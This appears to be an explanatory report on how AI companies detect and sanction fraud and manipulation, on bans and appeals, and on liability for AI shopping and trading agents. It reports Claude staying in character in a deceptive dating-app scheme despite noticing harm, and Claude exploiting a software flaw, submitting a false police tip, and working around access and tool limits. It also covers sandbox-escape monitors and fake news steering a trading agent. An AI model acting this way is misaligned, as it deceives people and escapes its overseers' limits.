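The fake dating agency mentioned earlier ran much of its business through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI named the operation "Date Bait" and concluded that it very likely came from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write ads for "Klub Romantis", a supposed dating and escort service, and targeted them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, a messaging app.

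On Telegram, the scammers combined automated messages with human operators who used ChatGPT. They steered each man to a fake dating platform, where a "mentor" urged him to complete tasks that each required a larger payment, such as a "VIP card" or a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented one more large fee, which they called "the kill", and blocked him once he had paid as much as he could.

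The operation also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and producing daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each victim. One user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". These requests were probably more incriminating than the romantic messages, which an honest user might also have written.

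OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer but did not disclose how it first found them. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify those figures.

In the scam-compound case, OpenAI got its first lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31. OpenAI found a network of accounts probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The network's members ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages and create images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

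Some of the users may have been victims too. Users kept records of workers' debts, wage deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances. It banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return.

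The largest recent dating fraud that Anthropic reported left fewer traces in the conversations. According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps would seem authentic. Anthropic had reported a much smaller operation, a romance-scam bot, the year before (Anthropic, 2025).

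The studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary, legitimate role-play app. No single exchange showed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but still answered in character.

Account signals were more useful here than the content. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. It banned the studio's accounts and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had misled app store reviewers.

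Providers use similar methods against covert attempts to manipulate political debate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills. The other criticized US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected the second group to a wider network on X partly because accounts in that network reposted a text the group had generated with ChatGPT. On another occasion, accounts from the group and the network quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention.

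OpenAI had a stake in that investigation because it depends on data centers and the wider network was also spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Outside confirmation is therefore more important than usual. X's response provides some, since X appears to have suspended the wider network's accounts on its own initiative.

All these reports describe cases that the companies caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are not typical misuse. The reports are good evidence of how providers investigate, but they can't show what share of fraud the providers detect.

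### What providers cannot see

A provider can see a scammer draft a message, but it usually can't see whether the scammer sent it or whether the victim paid. Messaging services and banks hold that evidence, so OpenAI's estimates of losses rely heavily on the scammers' own boasts and bookkeeping.

When an operation uses models from several companies, each company sees even less of the evidence. In the dating-app case, Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested replies for the paid workers, and an image model produced the profile pictures. The company behind the image model would have seen little more than requests for portraits. Companies can help each other by sharing information, though often only after the fact. In October 2025 OpenAI linked an influence operation it had disrupted the previous year to one that Anthropic had since exposed, and credited Anthropic's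 detailed report for the connection.

Privacy arrangements also limit investigations. Some business customers, such as hospitals or banks, may have good reasons to want zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and replies. A classifier can still check each message as it passes through, but investigators can't go back and read the conversation. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind an unauthorized research platform in May 2026, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data to offer their most capable biology models safely, though customers who value confidentiality may reasonably disagree about how much.

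Resellers create a similar problem by mixing many people's messages in one account. A provider that judges the account as a whole may miss a fraudster among the reseller's customers, or cut off all the customers because of one.

Fraud and manipulation are hardest to detect when people use open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where no provider sees the prompts and there is no account to ban. A refusal by a company's own model may then achieve little. In one example from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The status reports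 also described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones, in a much larger effort.

### When the user is an agent

A person in a chat usually sends one request at a time, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls after a single instruction, and each call might run a search, submit a form or send a payment. A provider that checked only the instruction and the final answer would miss most of what the agent did. Providers also have to check what the tools return, in case a web page contains a prompt injection.

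The individual steps in a scheme often look ordinary. Anthropic banned a customer in Russia who used Claude and browser agents to buy goods with both civilian and military uses while hiding who would receive them. The customer used them to request quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents, tasks that Anthropic said seemed "individually mundane".

Longer runs are also more likely to trigger false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly flags one innocent tool call in a thousand. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of innocent runs of 500 calls. Stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt many legitimate long tasks. Providers therefore need a much more accurate check or some way to judge the run as a whole.

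Judging the whole run takes time, and agents work fast. In one theft that Anthropic investigated, criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A reviewer who read a summary two days later could not have prevented it. The account holder may also be innocent. Another group of criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and that company was also one of their victims.

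The alternative is to check an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built it for its own tests, and it does not look for fraud. A similar check could screen payments by a customer's agent before they go through, as a broker's pre-trade check screens orders before they reach the market.

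OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal-agent platforms that act through accounts their users connect. Neither company appears to have published a detailed description of what its agent checks before buying something or sending a message. OpenAI was more specific about ChatGPT agent, an earlier product it launched in July 2025. It trained that agent to ask the user's permission before purchases and required the user to supervise certain tasks, such as sending email.

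Asking customers for permission protects them from an agent's mistakes and some hijackings. But it doesn't stop a customer who wants the agent to commit fraud, because that customer will approve the request. To catch that customer, the platform would have to examine the recipient, the content of the message or the customer's earlier activity.

### Anthropic's false tip to the police

An agent can also deceive someone even if no user intends it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

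The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model had submitted it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had already been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic disclosed the incident as part of a wider review. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. It notified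 the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing Claude's training.

The Philadelphia case lacked most of the signals that expose a fraudster. There was no malicious prompt, no suspicious payment and no network of linked accounts. But Anthropic faced none of the usual limits on what a company can see. It had set the task, it ran the model, and it could read the transcript because no customer's privacy was at stake.

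The delay is still a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic catches dishonest customers, because the company may monitor internal tests differently from customer traffic and a single form is hard to find among hundreds of millions of transcripts. In this case, the tip website's spam screening worked long before Anthropic's review, although it gave the police no sign that an AI agent had sent the tip.

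## What sanctions do AI companies impose, and what do their figures show?

When a model provider decides that a customer has broken its rules, the most it can do on its own is stop serving that customer. Anthropic and OpenAI list sanctions that range from refusing a single request to banning a whole organization, but they do not list fines. Kalshi, by contrast, could demand $71,356 from George Santos under the rulebook he had accepted.

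### From a refusal to a ban

A refusal withholds one answer but doesn't affect the user's account. ChatGPT can also end a conversation, for example over concerns about violence. To keep content from spreading, OpenAI can stop a user from sharing it, restrict access to a custom version of ChatGPT the user has built, or remove a post from its forum.

Warnings give users a chance to stop. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automatic system that kept a history of each account's violations and sent messages about possible termination. The company now issues warnings for harmful content, attempts to get around safeguards, and misuse of the API such as spam and phishing, according to its help page on account sanctions. Some warnings set a deadline for fixing the problem. OpenAI does not promise a warning in every case, and it can terminate an account immediately for serious violations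 such as uploading child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic's usage policy also allows it to slow an account down. This would hamper a scam like "Date Bait", which needs to message hundreds of targets at once, much more than it would bother someone who asks a few questions a day.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sometimes ask users to prove who they are. Anthropic began doing so in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Users submit a government ID and take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and stores the data. Anthropic said it asks only in a small number of cases where activity suggests fraud or abuse. Some users objected, and one wrote that "we are living in 1984". OpenAI may disable an account until its owner completes a required identity or age check.

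These checks intrude on privacy, but they make bans harder to evade, since a banned user can often come back with a new email address and a new passport is harder to get. They are less useful against resellers, because one person can pass the check and then sell access to many others.

A suspension is temporary. OpenAI distinguishes safety suspensions from restrictions on accounts that someone else seems to have broken into. It tells the owners of those restricted accounts to change their passwords and replace any exposed API keys.

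The heaviest sanction is a permanent ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for one: repeatedly violating the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. A person can therefore lose access to Claude because of where they opened their account, even if they never tried to harm anyone.

A ban does the most harm to a user who depends heavily on the account. A scammer with fifty accounts may accept losing one as a business expense, but a software company whose only product runs on the API could lose its income overnight.

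### How a business answers for its customers

Many people use Claude or the models behind ChatGPT through third-party apps, without having an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. The app's developer pays for the API. If one of the app's users tries to write phishing emails, the provider may be able to see only the developer's account.

Anthropic holds developers accountable for their users' combined violations, linking its warnings to thresholds of violating behavior "across their entire API account". It does not specify whether a threshold is a number of violations or a share of traffic, and the difference matters. Suppose two tutoring apps have 200,000 and 2,000 users, and one user in 2,000 misuses each app. The larger app has 100 offenders and the smaller has one. A fixed number would trigger a warning for the larger app, even though its users are no more likely to misuse it. A fixed share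 would treat the two apps alike, but it could let the larger one have 100 offenders without a warning.

Developers can protect themselves by screening their users' messages, and OpenAI suggests using its Moderation endpoint, which checks content for possible violations. The developer then becomes another first-line enforcer that warns and bans its own users. A US broker is in a similar position, but SEC rules require it to have controls, while the developer's duty comes from a contract.

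Some developers learn what they were supposed to control only after losing their accounts. In *Account Deactivated in Error* (2026), an appeal posted on OpenAI's developer forum, a UK-based developer explained that people used the API through the developer's consumer apps. The developer could not control where all those users were, had not known that their activity might raise a policy concern, and offered to add geographic restrictions. OpenAI's side is not public, so the developer's guess about the cause may be wrong.

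The same problem can arise inside a company. Anthropic can put an organization "on hold" because of unusual activity even if an individual member's own account is in good standing. That member can request a review. Pausing everyone is blunt, but it may be the only quick option if Anthropic can't tell which employee or employee's agent caused the activity.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

OpenAI tells users on its help page that a closure notice contains the reason and the available next steps. Its moderation policy is less firm, using the word "may". Users can appeal through a link in the notice or through a form, and OpenAI asks them to explain why the decision was a mistake. It also warns that misuse of the complaints process can lead to further action. This warning may discourage spammers from flooding the system, but it could also make honest users hesitate to appeal.

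Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out a form, after which its Safeguards team can investigate further. The company gives no deadline for a decision and warns that responses are taking longer than normal.

Several users have complained that they received a decision without a usable reason. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* (2026), a developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI closed an organization's account on March 30 without naming the policy at issue. The developer appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal within a day and ruled out further appeals. *Account Deactivated* (2026) described a similar experience in July. In *Open AI account blocked without clear reason*, another forum user called "recidivism", a reason OpenAI had apparently given someone, "very opaque".

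Agents add a new kind of dispute. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user who had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write commands for moving a server suspected that OpenAI had mistaken the commands for an attack. The user was guessing, but the explanation is plausible because legitimate server administration and a break-in can involve many of the same commands.

Other users doubt that a person reads their appeals. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, a user writing from Bali reported a rejection within seconds. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 EU report, in which OpenAI stated that human agents review appeals against terminations. But the report covered EU users in 2024, and OpenAI may handle other appeals differently.

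All these accounts are one-sided, and a real scammer would also protest innocence, so they can't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes. They do show that some users left the process without understanding what they were accused of, which is a problem even if every ban was correct.

Neither company explains in its appeals guidance why it would withhold details. The usual argument is that details help offenders. If a provider tells a fraudster that a shared payment card exposed a group of accounts, the group will use different cards next time. This is a good reason to conceal how the provider detected the violation, and sometimes the evidence too, but a much weaker reason not to name the rule. Telling users "we banned you for fraud" lets innocent ones know what to rebut and reveals little to fraudsters.

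Complaints may sometimes lead to improvements. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign against unexplained Claude bans, objected that banned users couldn't view or export their old conversations. Anthropic now lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

### When a shop bans another company's agent

Model providers ban their own customers, but a shop may want to keep out another company's agent while still welcoming the customer who sent it. Amazon has tried to do this in court and with a technical block.

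On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, called the Assistant, that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf. Amazon also complained that Perplexity had refused to stop when asked.

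Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company. If the company kept accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter, it violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before Amazon's case.

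On March 9, 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold eight days later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the customer's machine carries them out on Amazon's website. On the evidence before it, the court found that Perplexity did not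 communicate directly with Amazon's servers, so the customer had accessed them with Perplexity's help. Power Ventures was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place.

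The ruling concerns only two anti-hacking statutes, one federal and one Californian, and leaves open claims based on contracts or other legal wrongs. Cooley adds that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. An agent that runs entirely in its maker's data center could therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that works through the customer's browser, even if both place identical orders.

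The court also did not order Amazon to serve agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers saw a popup stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

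The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, the latest reported step in that case. Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon is now relying on contract law. But it was Amazon's customers who agreed to the Conditions of Use, and Amazon presumably doesn't want to sue them. It may have to show that Perplexity is also bound by the terms or wrongfully led customers to break them.

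Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing whether software is using an account, particularly if it suspects a hijacking. It also has a commercial interest in keeping people on its shopping pages, and it complained that agents bypass the personalized parts. The block could serve either interest. It applies to every Muse user, including those whose agents have never made a mistake, and an individual customer can do little about a dispute between Amazon and Meta.

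### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and overturns, which are bans it reversed after an appeal. The figures below come from its February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as share of bans | Overturns as share of appeals | Overturns as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
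| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and appeals rose at nearly the same rate, but the number of bans it reversed rose about 25-fold. If Anthropic had kept granting 3.3% of appeals, it would have reversed about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000.

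Anthropic gives no reason on its page for the jump in bans or the higher success rate of appeals. Between August 2025 and January 2026, it expanded the description of its enforcement, which had mentioned only violations of the usage policy, to include the consumer and commercial terms and the rules on supported regions. It is unclear whether Anthropic also changed what it counts. The new description was already in place for the 1.45 million figure, so the change in wording cannot by itself explain the later jump.

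The description shows that the 11.4 million bans are not a count of fraud or manipulation cases. The total may include people in unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by rule. It also doesn't separate consumer accounts from API accounts, or show how many accounts belonged to the same people. One operation with a thousand accounts can add a thousand bans. Warnings, suspensions and organizations on hold do not appear.

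The totals also don't measure how well Anthropic protects the public, because they leave out the offenders it missed and the harm it prevented. Banning a scammer counts as one ban whether it happens on the first day or after a hundred victims have paid.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Neither the 10.6% nor the 0.37% from the table is Anthropic's error rate. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and they probably differ from those who did not. The 0.37% would be the error rate only if every ban that nobody successfully challenged was correct.

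If Anthropic reverses only wrongful bans, its 42,000 overturns are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans, depending on what share of wrongly banned users appeal and what share of their appeals succeed. If half of them appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, there were about 93,000 wrongful bans, or 0.8% of the total. If only a tenth appeal and half of those appeals succeed, there were 840,000, or 7.4%.

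Many innocent users may not appeal, because opening a new account or switching to another company's chatbot may be easier, and some won't understand the notice. But innocent users have more reason to appeal than the owner of a thousand fake accounts. Reviewers can also reject good appeals or accept bad ones, and they may give someone a second chance after a correct ban.

The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% could therefore mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, got better at correcting them, or became more generous, or that a different mix of users appealed. Whatever the reason, Anthropic lifted 42,000 bans in six months, which is a lot of people but a tiny share of all bans.

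A random audit would answer the question much better. Anthropic could have independent reviewers re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans, whether or not anyone had appealed. If they found 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. A similar sample of active accounts could help estimate how many offenders the company misses, but it would have to be much larger because offenders are rare.

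Reviewing every appeal by hand also looks feasible. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or six months' work for nearly 70 people. Some appeals would take much longer, but a company that bans 11.4 million accounts can probably afford a review team several times that size.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI publishes less about bans in general. Its *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports that OpenAI made to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. It also gives the number of government requests for user data, but not a worldwide total of bans or appeals.

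The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, requires more detailed reports. These include some of the information missing from Anthropic's half-yearly totals, but they cover only part of each company's business.

| Publication | What it covers | What it discloses about enforcement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's half-yearly page | Banned accounts in general | Bans, appeals and overturns | No breakdown by rule or type of account |
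| Anthropic's EU report | Some features of Claude.ai, May–December 2025 | Content moderation, in the EU's standard format | Leaves out the rest of Claude.ai |
| OpenAI's EU report | ChatGPT and four other services, EU users, 2025 | Actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction | Counts warnings as suspensions |
| Kalshi's notice on Santos | One trader | Name, rules broken, gain and penalty | Covers a single case |

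OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows how easily readers could misread such figures. OpenAI counts warnings under "suspension", so that category can include accounts that never lost access. If OpenAI removes content and closes the account that posted it, it counts two actions. The services listed do not include the API, so the report is of little help in understanding how OpenAI treats businesses that build agents.

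Anthropic complains in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the required format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. The complaint is understandable, because the DSA was written mainly with social networks and online shops in mind, and most conversations with Claude are private. This also means that simply dividing Anthropic's EU figures by OpenAI's is not a reliable way to tell which company is stricter. OpenAI also warns that the data may not be comparable across services or from year to year.

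Google's disclosures are even harder to use for this purpose. The tables of official orders in its *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 have columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but none for its Gemini chatbot. More information about ChatGPT should follow, because the EU has placed it under the DSA's strictest tier. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

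Counts of enforcement actions also leave out the complaints that a company ignored. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's EU reporting form with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. It reported harmful ChatGPT content 20 times and got one response, according to its report *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and concerned the chatbot's replies, not fraud by other users, but it suggests that having a reporting channel doesn't guarantee a response.

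*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by independent researchers Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may come from new questions and newly added companies, though most companies scored in both years also did worse. Microsoft was not among the 13.

Earlier editions of the index scored companies on whether they disclosed how they enforce their usage policies, gave sanctioned users a justification and let them appeal. In response, several companies clarified in 2024 how their enforcement works. The overall score is a poor guide to enforcement because it also covers matters such as training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more, yet both were in a middle group that averaged 36.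 The index also rewards disclosure rather than fairness, so a company could earn credit for clearly describing a bad appeals process.

Kalshi's notice about Santos gives far more detail than anything a model provider publishes about an ordinary ban. Readers can see which rules he broke and judge whether the penalty was reasonable. Model providers shouldn't copy this in full, because they ban people on suspicion and in enormous numbers, and publicly naming an innocent user as a fraudster could do more damage than the ban. They could still publish the number of bans and overturns for each rule, separately for consumers and API customers, without naming anyone or revealing how they detect abuse.

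## Who answers for a trade placed by a customer's AI agent?

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer answers for every trade an AI agent places. Federal rules separately require brokers to control the orders they send to the market. No US securities rule deals specifically with the company whose model chose the trade.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Unlike Amazon, which tries to keep other companies' agents out, Robinhood (2026) began allowing them on May 27, 2026. Customers can connect Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or any other agent that supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use outside services.

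The customer opens a separate account for the agent and puts money into it. The agent can trade only in that account, but Robinhood lets it read the account numbers, positions, balances and order histories of all the customer's accounts. Someone who hijacked the agent could see what was in the customer's main portfolio but could not sell it.

Robinhood customers can review each of the agent's orders beforehand or let it trade without asking. Robinhood shows the agent's activity in a live feed and sends a notification after each trade, which can only help the customer stop the next one. Customers can disconnect the agent with one tap, but this may not cancel orders the broker has already received. Robinhood warned employees testing an in-house agent, in its agreement with them, that switching the agent off would not cancel such orders, and the same is probably true of outside agents.

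Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, when the company had 27.7 million customers. Some used the accounts mainly for research, and others had several agents compete to see which did best. In *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*, Robinhood (2026) reported on September 29 that more than 150,000 customers had opened an agent account and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day for each of those customers, presumably mostly to fetch information. Finder gives later figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades since the launch, or roughly $8,000 per customer.

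Robinhood is not alone. The broker Public began offering agents in March and SoFi launched a similar product in June, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*

Robinhood said in its announcement that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". Customers assume all the risk of the agents' orders. But Robinhood also promised that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. With an outside agent, the customer's conversation takes place on Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems, and Robinhood did not explain how its staff would see it. If they can see it, Robinhood has evidence of customers' intentions that brokers usually lack, which would make it harder for the company to claim later that it couldn't have known a trade wasn't what the customer wanted.

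The disclaimer will also be less convincing for Robinhood Agents, the in-app agents the company announced in September. Customers choose a model from one of several AI companies, but Robinhood provides the tools, the connection and a choice of paid data services, including one that tracks social media chatter about thousands of stocks. Robinhood turns trade approval on by default, but customers can turn it off.

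### Following an abusive order

Suppose a customer tells an agent to make quick profits in a thinly traded stock and lets it trade without approval. The agent uses spoofing to sell shares at a higher price. The customer has never heard of spoofing and wasn't watching.

The contract treats these decisions as the customer's own, but to punish the customer for manipulation, the SEC would generally have to show that the customer intended to deceive the market or was at least reckless. That would be difficult after one episode, and easier if the customer had received fifty notifications of similar trades and let the agent continue.

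Anthropic or OpenAI could close the customer's account for breaking its usage policy, but neither has a specific duty under securities law to screen the agent's orders. The SEC can pursue a company that knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help to someone who violates securities law. A model provider that received only one vague instruction to make money would have a good defense. Traders who lost money could not bring the same claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private investors cannot sue for aiding securities fraud. An agent platform such as Cursor is in much the same position as a model provider.

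Besides checking orders and watching for manipulation, the broker generally has to file a confidential report with the Treasury Department if it suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more. It is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, so a customer could be under suspicion because of an agent's trades without knowing it.

The exchange and FINRA can examine the broker's conduct, but they can't fine the customer and would have to refer the case to the SEC.

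It is harder to say who should answer for a trade that an outsider caused. FINRA warned in its oversight report for 2027 that criminals increasingly use stolen logins to buy small stocks through other people's accounts and push up the price. If a customer trades through an agent, criminals might be able to influence the trades without a login. In an experiment called AutoRedTrader, Ren and colleagues generated fake financial news and refined it according to a trading agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items entered the agent's decision-making, and 26.7% changed the trade. A customer whose agent traded on such a story would be a victim, but would still bear the loss under Robinhood's terms.

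However, Robinhood's terms cannot remove its duties to regulators. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or the rules of a self-regulatory organization. Robinhood can agree with customers on who bears a loss, but it must still meet its supervisory duties even if its terms disclaim them.

### What brokers have to check

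The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, contains the main duty to check orders in advance. A broker must have controls that reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, are obviously mistaken in price or size, or look like accidental duplicates. The broker must also block trades in securities that it or the customer may not trade, let only authorized people use the trading system, and send immediate trade reports to its surveillance staff. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

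The SEC's first case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a large trading firm. In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on August 1 incoming customer orders activated it. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened that day, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

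The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, finding that it had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. Such a control would have flagged that 212 orders had gone in and 4 million had come out, even if nobody at Knight understood the faulty code. A broker can protect itself against a malfunctioning AI agent in the same way, by limiting the agent's orders without knowing how the model reached its decisions.

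A broker also cannot leave this job to its customers. Wedbush Securities admitted in 2014 that it had broken the rule and paid $2.44 million. It had let many customers send orders through trading platforms that Wedbush did not directly and exclusively control. A customer can sensibly tell an agent never to spend more than $500, but that instruction cannot replace the broker's own limit.

The rule covers only access to exchanges and similar trading venues, and the duty falls on the broker whose access the order uses. If Robinhood passes an agent's order to a wholesaler that sends it to an exchange, the wholesaler must run the checks. If the wholesaler fills the order itself, the order never reaches an exchange, and the rule may not apply.

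The other limitation is that spoofing usually becomes visible only after several orders. The credit check will reject a $50,000 order from an agent with $5,000 in its account, but the agent might still move the price of a thinly traded stock with orders that are each well within its limit. The separate account caps the customer's losses but does much less to protect other traders.

FINRA's supervision rule fills some of the gap. It applies however an order reaches the market and requires a broker to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. In March 2025 FINRA fined two Robinhood companies $26 million for a range of failures, including missing manipulative trading and account takeovers by hackers. FINRA punished Robinhood for failing to notice and report suspicious activity, not for the trades themselves. A broker with good surveillance may therefore escape punishment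 even if a customer manipulates a stock.

FINRA has so far given brokers little specific guidance on customers' agents. Ruppert listed agents that execute trades among the types FINRA's staff had discussed with firms, but said these observations created no new requirements. In December 2026, FINRA went somewhat further in its 2027 report, suggesting that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs of their activity and make clear who can shut them down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA also suggested giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

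A customer's agent can't trade without access to a trading system. FINRA's suggestions seem to concern agents that brokers use in their own work, so they probably don't mean that Robinhood's product breaks a rule. But brokers that accept customers' agents still have to work out for themselves what reasonable supervision requires.

FINRA's registration rules for individuals have a similar gap. A broker's employee who is mainly responsible for designing a stock-trading algorithm must register with FINRA and pass an exam. This requirement does not cover the engineers who trained Claude or a customer who turns it into a trading algorithm with a one-sentence instruction.

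### India puts a label on the algorithm

India regulates the algorithm more directly. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules for retail customers who trade automatically through brokers' APIs. SEBI postponed the start twice, then required every broker to comply with the whole framework from April 1, 2026.

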